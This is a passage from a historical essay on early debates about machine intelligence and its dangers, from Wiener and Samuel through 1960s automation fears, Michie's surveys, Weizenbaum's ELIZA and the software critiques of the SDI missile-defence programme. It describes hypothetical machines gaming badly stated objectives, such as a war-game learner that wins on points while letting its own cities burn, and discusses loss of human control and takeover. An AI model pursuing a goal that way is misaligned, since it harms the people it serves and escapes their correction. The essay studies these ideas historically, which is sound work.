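Wiener's most serious example combines all of these points. He thought a learning machine might well be put in charge of starting a nuclear war or, in his words, of programming "the pushing of the button". The checkers program had learned from real games, but a machine could not learn about nuclear war from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons changed so quickly that the experience would be out of date anyway. Wiener concluded that the machine would have to learn from war games, which have rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything the country values, including its survival.

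Suppose the rules award a point for every enemy missile base destroyed and deduct nothing for lost cities. A strategy that destroys 90 bases and loses every city beats one that destroys 80 bases and loses none. In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that victory would be the machine's goal even if it meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had written survival into the definition of victory. He doubted they would. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so people could only guess at the damage, and he thought generals, missile companies and others had reasons to prefer low estimates.

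Wiener separately compared machines to slaves. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by duller Romans must often have dominated their masters. In the same way, he wrote, Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines became more capable. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own, while the broom and the bottle factory have none and cause trouble by obeying. Wiener could have left out the slave comparison without weakening the rest of the article, and it gave his critics something easy to attack.

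Wiener ranked machines by how much of their own procedure they could revise, much as Good had done in the IBM report. Machines with a fixed policy were already very successful, and engineers were beginning to build machines whose policy improved with learning. Wiener saw no definite limit to this improvement, but he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, whereas Good predicted that machines would soon surpass people in everything. Wiener's argument requires a machine that is better than its operators at one task.

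At the end of the article, Wiener applied the point about speed to science itself. Science moves slowly compared with a human life, so an individual scientist sees only a small part of what their work will lead to. Wiener still thought incomplete knowledge was better than none. But he called it naive to assume that the faster people rushed to use their new powers, the better, and he asked scientists to imagine where those powers might lead.

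### What Wiener proposed to do

Wiener offered few remedies in the article, and some readers may have taken it as an argument against learning machines altogether. He was more practical in *God and Golem*, where he wrote that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if it goes wrong. He would have hated to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. For machine translation, he recommended that an expert human translator correct the machine's work, as a teacher corrects pupils, because linguists could not state the rules of good translation precisely enough for a machine to apply them alone.

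Engineers design "failsafe" devices to fail harmlessly, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought this technique was legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers already understood, but of very little value against one they had not recognized. He also expected the people in charge to resist the extra thinking that automation required. He called some of them "gadget worshipers", who admired machines partly because a machine let them avoid responsibility for a terrible decision. He compared this to the custom of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges.

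### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He wrote that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, reprints this passage without the words "Wiener to the contrary", which Pessimists Archive keeps. Those words make clear that Samuel was defending the opinion Wiener had asked his readers to give up.

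Samuel granted that a machine can seem to have intentions. He argued that these are either the programmer's intentions, stated in advance, or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from them using rules the programmer also supplied. The checkers program may seem to want to command more squares, but it favours those squares only because Samuel told it to win and gave it a method for finding out what helps. When the program increases the weight on mobility, it is revising its estimate of how much mobility helps it win, and winning is still Samuel's aim.

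Samuel expected programs that would change the rules by which they derived their subsidiary intentions, and even machines that would design and build better machines, the step that led Good to write of an explosion. But he insisted that a machine "will not and cannot" do any of these things until someone has instructed it how to proceed. In his view, however elaborate the process became, the machine would still be carrying out human wishes and would not develop a will of its own. He wrote that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

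That last choice is too narrow. Nobody picks their own genes or upbringing, but we still say that people's intentions belong to them. Many philosophers think that human actions have physical causes and that people still have wills. So where an intention came from does not by itself determine whose it is.

The rest of Samuel's reply is strong, because anyone who predicts a revolt of the machines has to explain where the machines would get the motive. Good didn't explain in 1970 why his machine would mind being switched off, and Wiener's comparison with the Greek slave assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have wishes of its own. Samuel's checkers program is evidence against that assumption, because it came to play better than he did while still pursuing the aim he had given it. His account also leaves the responsibility with the people who write and use the programs.

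### Where they disagreed

Wiener's main argument, however, requires a badly stated objective and a delay before anyone can notice and intervene, not a machine with a will. Samuel's analysis fits a machine that makes too many bottles on its owner's instruction. The owner's stated intention is maximum output, and the subsidiary intention is to keep the line running when the warehouse is full. In the war game, the stated intention is to win on points, and the subsidiary intention may be to let the cities burn. Both subsidiary intentions follow from the programmer's aim by the programmer's rules, and both lead to disaster. Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover these cases, because nothing in the machine has broken.

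Wiener and Samuel also used "put in" in different senses. Whoever invented the rules of chess put in every legal game, in the sense that the rules determine which games are legal, but nobody has foreseen them all. Samuel put the winning weights into his program in that sense. Wiener agreed in *God and Golem* that "in one sense" the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence. He denied only that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits, because then the designer should have had no difficulty beating it. A passage printed in *Creative Computing* (1977) similarly says it is wrong to suppose that a programmer can accurately predict what a learning program will do, because its processing can be so complex.

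Samuel was right that the machine has no will, and Wiener was right that its programmer can't foresee everything it will do, so the two men could have agreed about most of the argument. The remaining question was whether unforeseen behaviour could do serious damage before anyone stopped it. That depends on how fast the machine works, what it controls and whether its makers can test it safely first, rather than on the meaning of "intention".

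Samuel could have replied that engineers don't usually have to state a purpose perfectly before they start, because they can test the machine on something small, see what goes wrong and change the instructions. This is a good reply, though he doesn't make it in the best-known passages of his article. He had improved his own program by letting it play and lose. Wiener could answer that some tasks allow no realistic trial. His argument is therefore strong for nuclear war, which nobody can rehearse, and rather weak for a bottle factory, where an owner who checks the output can correct a mistake in the first week.

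### How people received the warning

The press was more interested in whether machines would take over. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper pages on the dispute, including one with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil" and one from 1960 announcing that IBM experts saw no threat to man's world from electronic brains. Some reporters presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Wiener had partly invited the comparison by mentioning Butler twice, but as a result newspaper readers saw the part of his argument that Samuel had answered best. Samuel's employer sold computers and had an interest in keeping the public calm, but that doesn't weaken his argument, and he was better placed than anyone else to know what the checkers program could do.

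People who worked with computers still argued most about whether machines could think at all. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, wrote an essay called "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines". A bibliography reprinted by JF Ptak Science Books (2011) dates it to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply. The information scientist Mortimer Taube published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961. Anyone who shared Taube's opinion had little reason to discuss a warning about machines that outthink their makers. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, took a position between the sceptics and Wiener. He described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and as a serious attempt to pass on to machines some problems that then seemed to require human intelligence. He also thought it would reduce unemployment caused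 by technology, which Wiener believed was already a serious problem.

Samuel had not softened his criticism of Wiener by 1981. That year the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's papers, asked him to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. He called the early paper level-headed but thought the 1960 article showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In one draft he wrote that Wiener, who had died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". He also complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

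Judging by the early paper, Wiener had probably not changed his mind as much as this implies. Samuel quotes Wiener's statement that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this conclusion still held in 1981. It also fits the bottle factory and the war game, where the fault lies in what people asked for. Samuel would have had much less to refute if the later article had included that statement and left out the Greek slave.

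Later readers have split in a similar way. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about technology, groups Wiener's prophecies with Butler's as ones that didn't come true. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* describes the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice as strikingly close to current discussions of AI risk. The Pessimists Archive verdict fits Wiener's talk of machine dominance better than his main argument, in which he set no date and said only what to be careful about when using a machine that nobody can stop in time.

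Samuel had more evidence in 1981 than in 1960. Computers had spread through offices and laboratories, and he could fairly say that they had done much more good than harm. But his comments to Masani show that little of this evidence tested Wiener's argument. Samuel noted that the automatic factory had been slow to arrive, largely because engineers had underestimated how much even menial factory work depends on vision, and that it was "still not fully realized". He now expected computers to take on many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, and feared that this would only have made Wiener's obsession worse.

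## 1963 to 1979: fear for jobs, and researchers who thought it too early to act

Most Americans who worried about computers in the 1960s worried about jobs, whereas Good and Wiener wrote about machines that might outthink their makers or act too fast for them. Unemployment had been about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, but it stayed at or above 5.5 per cent in the early 1960s, while factories were installing self-regulating machines. In 1963 *Life* magazine showed one of these, a machining tool called the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace (Akst, *Automation Anxiety*, 2013). The historian McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and the public in *Confronting Automation*.

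### The Triple Revolution

The best-known statement of this fear came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and scientists that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. On 22 March it sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals: nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights, and "cybernation", its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

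The committee argued that because most people get their income from a job, machines that produce more and more with less and less labour leave the workers they displace without the wages to buy what the machines could make. Companies then produce less than they could and other workers lose their jobs too, so people are poor while factories stand idle. The committee thought this had already begun. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before, and the committee expected the growth to speed up further. It also thought the official count of four million unemployed missed another four million, because it left out people who had given up looking for work.

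The committee accepted automation, writing that "wealth produced by machines rather than by men is still wealth," and asked the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. It also asked for public works, housing and 100,000 additional teachers a year to ease the transition. Two members, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a footnote that such measures suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one of abundance.

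### The reply from weak demand

Many economists disagreed with the committee about the cause of unemployment. They blamed too little spending by consumers, companies and government, which they thought the government could correct by cutting taxes or spending more. In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to look into the matter. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), mostly supported these economists' view.

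Its reasoning comes down to a sum. When output per hour rises, the country needs fewer hours of work to make the same goods. When the labour force grows, more people need jobs. When the average working year gets shorter, the same work employs more people. So unemployment stays level only if

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − rate at which average hours fall

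If output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year, the labour force grows by 1.5 per cent and average hours fall by 0.5 per cent, output must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. Faster technical progress raises that figure, but so does a high birth rate twenty years earlier, and in either case more spending can make output grow fast enough to stop unemployment rising.

Output had grown by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, when unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. This is good evidence against the claim in the committee's memorandum that machines had surpassed the abilities of the unemployed. If they had, the tax cuts of 1964 should have done little for the unemployed. The Vietnam War complicates this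 evidence, because military spending also creates jobs, but much of the fall in unemployment came before the war had grown large.

The commission did find that technical progress had sped up. Output per hour had risen by 2 per cent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 per cent a year since. But it found no sharp break, and it did not expect one soon because discoveries still took years to reach the market. In a sample of 20 major innovations, the typical time between a discovery and the recognition that it could make money had fallen from 30 years before the First World War to 9 years after the Second, and bringing a product to market took about another 5 years. An invention that would change the economy by 1976 would therefore probably already be visible in 1966.

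Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum, was not satisfied with the argument from demand. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, he pointed out that output had grown by as much as 6 per cent in a year without creating jobs for the people who needed them most: the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission partly agreed. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", meaning that machines help determine who loses a job and where, while total spending determines how many people are out of work and for how long. Even when spending was high, a coal miner in a town with one mine could lose his job and find no other nearby. Akst thinks the commission was largely right about the economy as a whole, but finds that automation did disproportionate harm to less-skilled workers in the following decades.

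The two sides were closer on remedies than on causes. The commission, too, recommended a minimum family income, and it wanted the government to employ people no one else would hire. Three union leaders on the commission, including Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers, complained that the report lacked urgency, and two businessmen complained that it gave too little credit to technology. Thomas Watson of IBM dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made them.

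The American Interest, a magazine that looked back on this debate, says it ended almost instantly. Unemployment fell to 3.4 per cent during the Vietnam War, and people found other things to argue about. But the commission had considered only the next ten years and said it had not tried to address the distant future. It showed that machines were not the main cause of unemployment in 1964, which leaves open what would happen if machines could one day do nearly all paid work.

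Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had an answer to that. He thought that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he denied that this would leave people with nothing to do. The economist Robert Heilbroner objected that demand must eventually reach a ceiling, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that he had great respect for people's ability to think up ways of spending money. He was right about people's appetites, though he overestimated how fast their incomes would grow. His reply doesn't settle the harder question of whether companies would hire people to satisfy those appetites if machines could do it more cheaply.

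### Handing decisions to computers

Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in the business magazine *Fortune* in October 1964, treated unemployment as the least interesting of the fears about computers. It also described the fear that computers would become so intelligent that people would hold a humiliatingly inferior place in the world, and the fear that people would let computers make important decisions, including moral ones, because their answers looked so neat.

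Burck took the second of these from an article in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. In one of their examples, a computer finds the cheapest route for a new highway from the physical facts. If nobody programs it to consider ugliness, it will leave that out, and officials may accept the route as correct without noticing the omission. Johnson and Kobler also thought that computers appealed to people who wanted to escape responsibility, much as Wiener had said of his "gadget worshipers". And they feared that military computers would react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to use their judgment.

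The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that people can usually be relied on to act sensibly when the unexpected happens, because human thought serves many motives at once. A computer, he said, has only one aim and handles only the situations its programmer anticipated. He saw no harm in this for technical problems, where everyone knows what counts as success, but a great deal of harm in social, military and government decisions.

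Burck called these warnings one-sided because they rested on supposition and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. But he granted that only fools would ignore them. His main reassurance was that a company that surrendered its judgment to a machine would soon lose business to smarter rivals. This is true if the machine's decisions are bad for the company. But if they are profitable, a company that insists on careful human judgment will lose business to one that doesn't. Competition also offers no protection when the highway department or the air force makes the decision, because they don't compete for business.

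Burck relied on Arthur Samuel to address the fear of superior machines. Samuel added to his reply to Wiener that people could instruct a machine only by understanding more than it did, so they would remain superior. But he now allowed an apparent exception, that somebody might build a machine as complex as the brain and it might act independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because so little was known about how the brain's cells connect.

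Marvin Minsky of MIT was less sure that understanding would keep pace. He told Burck's readers that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years, if very smart people worked very long hours on them. In a September 1966 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he argued that to improve itself substantially, a program would need some understanding of how it solves problems and, as Good had also said, some ability to recognize an improvement. Minsky saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have both, although the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

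Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs could really improve themselves. He left open whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to", and didn't say why anyone might not want to. *Scientific American* calls the passage a veiled warning, and a reader could miss it. Minsky was certain that intelligent machines would completely change human life, but he didn't say that the change would be bad, and in the excerpt he proposes nothing to prepare for it.

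### What researchers said when asked

In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed a larger group of researchers, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Michie, a wartime colleague of Good and Turing, ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. He reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), a *Nature* article based on lectures he had given the previous November.

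According to the *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, an organization that collects forecasts about AI, about half of the respondents saw a negligible risk of an ultimate "take-over" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Most of the others called the risk substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Almost nobody expected computers to reach roughly the intelligence of an adult human in less than 20 years, and the answers divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Most respondents also thought that success would enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

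Surprisingly many respondents called the risk substantial in 1972, when no program could hold a sensible conversation about an ordinary day. But it's hard to know what they meant, because "substantial" could mean one chance in twenty or one in two, and "ultimate" could mean in fifty years or in five hundred. Recent surveys of AI researchers ask for probabilities and dates for this reason. Michie also says little in his article about how he chose the 67 people, how many others he asked and how many skipped the question about a takeover. People who already found the subject interesting may have been more likely to answer. The poll does show that the worry was common among people who built these systems and not confined to Good and a few others, but it doesn't show how worried they were.

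AI Impacts was unsure whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell (2023) identifies the questionnaire as Michie's in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a study of Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) took a more practical approach in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. The four researchers, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each might lead to. They then surveyed AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own. They asked when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, whether its uses and consequences were possible, and whether they were desirable.

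The question about desirability went beyond most forecasting, because an expert could say that something was likely and also unwelcome. However, a list of products leads people to consider the effects of one product at a time, so it is a poor way to find out about a danger like Good's, which comes from what very capable machines might do in general. The study described machines as still far from the complexity of human thought, and Powell notes that it also reported a "strong mood of optimism".

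### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie had used the same questionnaire at a small conference a few months before his lectures. Ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting. The group included John McCarthy, who had helped name the field and now worked at Stanford, and researchers from Edinburgh, IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a "lay assessor". Michie had put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list, but Powell finds no sign of Wiener's article. The director of the villa thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came, but the organizers counted her among the wives, so nobody recorded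 anything she may have said.

Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the topics. The dangers on it are remarkably varied:

- loss of freedom, as people transfer decisions to machines
- loss of control, because nobody can understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities and disregard human values
- aids for "political megalomaniacs"
- new means for a democratic majority to detect, persuade and coerce people
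- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

They also discussed countermeasures, such as having governments monitor who had access to large databases. To guard against loss of control, they wanted research on programs that could understand other programs. But the statement they signed at the end recommended no action. In it, they acknowledged increasingly important social consequences and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate".

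Powell argues that this was disingenuous. The participants had speculated for five days, with a questionnaire that asked for dates, so they can't have thought it was too early to speculate. She suggests two other motives. McCarthy expected AI to help people foresee the consequences of different policies, which made waiting seem wise. Michie feared for his funding. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was assessing British AI research for the government, and Michie knew before the conference that the assessment would go against him. In a letter of February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should "either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". Michie had first proposed a conference on the "social responsibility" of researchers, devoted entirely to threats such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time it took place, the title referred to "implications" and the agenda included benefits.

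Powell is right that the participants contradicted themselves, and the change of agenda does look like the work of a man who needed to defend his field. But it is harder to accuse McCarthy of insincerity. In his 1973 memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he told American funders that progress in the theory had been "disappointingly slow" and that nobody knew enough to plan a project likely to produce high intelligence by a given date. He would hardly have volunteered this if he had only been protecting his budget. He gave the same reason for waiting. Any technique for keeping AI from getting out of hand should rest on a better understanding of intelligence, so there was little that anyone could or should do yet.

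The technology of the time supports him on this point. The best-known programs moved toy blocks or steered a slow robot through a few specially prepared rooms, and they worked by manipulating symbols according to rules that people had written. Powell notes that researchers later largely abandoned this approach for neural networks, and that many of the harms foreseen at Serbelloni came about through methods the group had not considered. A safety technique designed for the programs of 1972 might well have been useless for later systems.

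McCarthy's reasons for not worrying were less convincing. He wrote that people would be able to control AI if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain by producing uncontrollable AI, even in a war. He thought the main danger was its "successful use by the bad guys". But machines can also get out of control when their owners want to control them, as in Wiener's examples of the bottle factory and the war game. A country in cut-throat competition might also accept a risk that it would otherwise refuse, which follows from a danger that McCarthy's own colleagues had just listed.

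"Too early" is also a bad excuse where the danger didn't depend on intelligent machines. By 1972, governments and companies already kept computerized files on millions of people, which a megalomaniac could have used. Sweden passed a law on computerized personal records in 1973, and the United States passed its Privacy Act in 1974. Neither law required an understanding of intelligence. The researchers could have called for such laws without giving up any of their own work, and Green's outline shows that they had thought of something similar.

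Michie, at least, seems to have thought the subject couldn't wait. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and he tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He invited a historian and a Labour cabinet minister, Shirley Williams. Balfour told him the others showed little support for the study, and the second conference never took place.

### The Lighthill report

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of the field and comments by several researchers, including Michie. Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of two of them, automation for practical purposes and computer models that helped explain the brain. He thought the third, "building robots", was worthwhile only if it connected the other two, and he judged that it had not. McCarthy objected that this ruled out the study of intelligence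 as a subject of its own, whether in brains or in machines, which was what most people in the field thought they were doing.

The report advised moving money towards industrial and biomedical applications, and Michie's research lost much of its support. American researchers were under similar pressure, because AI depended heavily on military research money, which Congress had required since 1969 to serve a direct military purpose. Powell notes that academics in both countries turned increasingly to private companies.

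These cuts gave researchers several reasons to keep quiet about distant dangers. They fell hardest on attempts at general intelligence, which Good's and Minsky's warnings were about. Warning that machines might take over also implied that the field would succeed spectacularly, and extravagant promises had just got it into trouble. A modest program useful to a factory or a hospital was much easier to defend. Hardly anyone was working on the dangers in 1972, before the cuts, so the loss of funding did not silence a movement, but it made Michie's efforts to start one more difficult.

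### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer science professor at MIT, gave the most forceful warning of the decade, though he did not think machines were about to become intelligent. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without appearing stupid.

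ELIZA looked for keywords in a sentence and chose the one with the highest rank. It broke the sentence apart around that keyword, swapped words such as "I" and "you", and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, a rule for sentences containing "you" and later "me" would turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule would have done the same with any verb, and ELIZA had no representation of hatred or of the person typing. If it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

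People confided in it anyway. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations, they accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was even more shocked that some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs into a nearly automatic form of therapy. He had expected them to think that helping a patient required understanding the patient.

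Weizenbaum thus had evidence for the fear that *Fortune* had described in 1964 as supposition. His users had treated a very simple machine as if it understood them, even when they knew how it worked. The evidence is anecdotal, and he did not try to count how many people reacted this way or measure how long it lasted. Still, it shows that people can come to rely on a machine emotionally long before it is intelligent, which has become important again with today's chatbots.

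The book's main argument distinguishes what computers can do from what they ought to do. Weizenbaum granted that a computer might one day reach decisions in court or in psychiatry, but he thought it should not, for two reasons that he did not always keep separate. The first was that a machine has no body, childhood or family, so it can't have the wisdom that people get from living a human life. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The second was that some relationships depend on respect, understanding and love between people, and that replacing a person with a machine in them would be wrong even if the machine performed well. Better machines could weaken the first reason but not the second, though applying the second requires some way of telling which tasks depend on such relationships.

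In his review, McCarthy attacked that weakness and called the book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum had described some research as obscene, and McCarthy feared officials could use such a vague standard to forbid whatever they disliked. He thought using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was advanced enough, and thought psychiatry might not be either. Weizenbaum had also quoted him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question, as long as it included the word "eventually".

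McCarthy was right to ask for a clearer standard, and right that a sick person may care more about getting better than about who treats them. But his test is harder to apply than he admitted. People felt understood by ELIZA, which understood nothing, so a patient's satisfaction is poor evidence of a cure. His answer about judges also missed part of the objection. A defendant may want a judge who can be questioned, blamed and removed from office, and telling a computer more facts about the law doesn't provide that.

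Weizenbaum had called the leading researchers an "artificial intelligentsia" and accused them of failing to question what their work did to people. This was unfair to some of them. Michie, for example, had put an earlier paper of Weizenbaum's on the reading list for Serbelloni, and both men worried about programs that nobody can understand. But Michie believed the growth of knowledge was on balance a force for good, and in his own review of the book he wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy".

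## 1980 to 1999: military computers and the idea of a singularity

In the 1970s Weizenbaum had worried about people handing decisions to computers that understood nothing. In the 1980s the most frightening of these decisions was how to respond to a nuclear attack, and some computer scientists and journalists argued that computers were too unreliable to be trusted with it. Meanwhile the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge expected machines to surpass people and doubted that anyone could prevent it. The two groups had little to say to each other, because the critics of military computers feared that the machines would fail, while Moravec and Vinge wrote about what would follow if machines succeeded.

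### Computers and the nuclear trigger

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that paid for much of American AI research, began a programme called Strategic Computing in 1983. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years. It wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders run a battle. Much of this relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules of thumb collected from human specialists. A naval system might contain the rule that an aircraft is probably hostile if it approaches fast and doesn't answer the radio.

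In March of the same year, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a plan for satellites that would detect Soviet missiles and shoot them down. SDI was a separate programme, but it also needed computers that could act faster than people.

Stan Norris, a researcher at the Center for Defense Information, wrote in *The Nation* in 1983 about robots for future battlefields and a CIA project on computers that would form hypotheses from intelligence data. As Kreitner recounts, Norris feared that such technology would add to "the danger of war by miscalculation", and thought security would come from negotiation. In 1985 Paul Edwards, then a graduate student, warned in the same magazine that DARPA was putting part of the nuclear trigger "in the ghostly hands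 of a machine". He argued that computers could never be trusted with nuclear weapons because the people who program them can never anticipate every situation.

People can't anticipate every situation either, so Edwards needed to show that officers would do better than computers. The best example, still secret when he wrote, came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. His guess shows the kind of doubt that a programmer might not have thought to include, though one good guess doesn't prove that officers are generally more reliable.

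The main opposition within the profession came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group to a mailing list on nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an American air-defence computer system. The group modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. It later named an award after Norbert Wiener.

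CPSR's members argued in newsletters, articles and talks that the software for both Strategic Computing and SDI would probably contain errors, and that nobody should build either. They also debated whether to just say that such weapons were wrong. The argument about errors could persuade people who disagreed with their politics, but it would become less convincing if the software improved.

### Parnas's argument

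David Parnas made the technical argument in the most detail. He was a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, and he had no general objection to weapons research. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the SDI's managers on computing, and sent them eight short essays with his resignation letter.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. If you put slightly more weight on a beam, it bends slightly more, so you can learn a lot about the cases in between from a few tests. A small change in a program's input can send it down a different path, and there are too many paths to test them all. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations of them, which would take a computer 40 trillion years to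 check at a billion combinations a second.

Programmers make software reliable by trial and error. Parnas described the navy flying programmers to ships by helicopter to fix programs, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Missile-defence software could not become reliable in this way, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack beforehand, and a real one might be over in half an hour, leaving no time to correct errors. The enemy could also change its warheads and decoys on the day of battle and attack the computer network.

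He did not think better methods would solve the problem. Mathematicians can prove that some programs meet their specifications, but the programs in the proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and SDI would need millions of lines. Even with a proof, the specification might be wrong, as in Wiener's war game, where the machine wins by the rules even though its country is lost.

Parnas expected even less from AI, which he compared to artificial flowers that look real only from a distance. He found that the rules of thumb that programmers got from experts were inconsistent and incomplete. When a case turned up that the rules didn't cover, programmers added another rule, which made the program's behaviour hard to predict. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, and if none could, programmers would have no expert to copy.

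He concluded that the software might happen to work, but nobody could know beforehand that it would. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) pointed out that a country that can't trust its defence can't give up deterrence, so Reagan's goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons was out of reach.

### The defenders' answer

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, replied in *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985). Its members agreed that nobody could test the whole defence except in a war, and that controlling the battle was the project's hardest problem. But they thought industry could develop the necessary software within several years if the system's design made the task easier. They criticized contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and treating software as something to add later.

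The panel recommended groups of satellites that could mostly act on their own. Close coordination, for example to stop two satellites from shooting at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases, and it would make the software much harder to test. With looser coordination, engineers could test a few parts and infer how the whole would perform. The panel noted that planners already reason this way about nuclear missiles. If one type hits its target in 16 trials out of 20, they expect about 80 out of 100 to hit in a war. The panel also wanted engineers to simulate very large numbers of battles, and to keep testing the satellites with simulated attacks after launch.

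The calculation about missiles works because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's. Satellites that run the same program are less independent, because if the program mistakes a new decoy for a warhead, every satellite will make the same mistake at once. Trials with old decoys won't reveal the error, however many are run. Simulation doesn't help much either, because programmers can simulate only the decoys they have thought of. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticism applied to decentralized designs too. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a press report of the hearing, adds that Danny Cohen, who led the panel, and Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories vigorously disputed his arguments.

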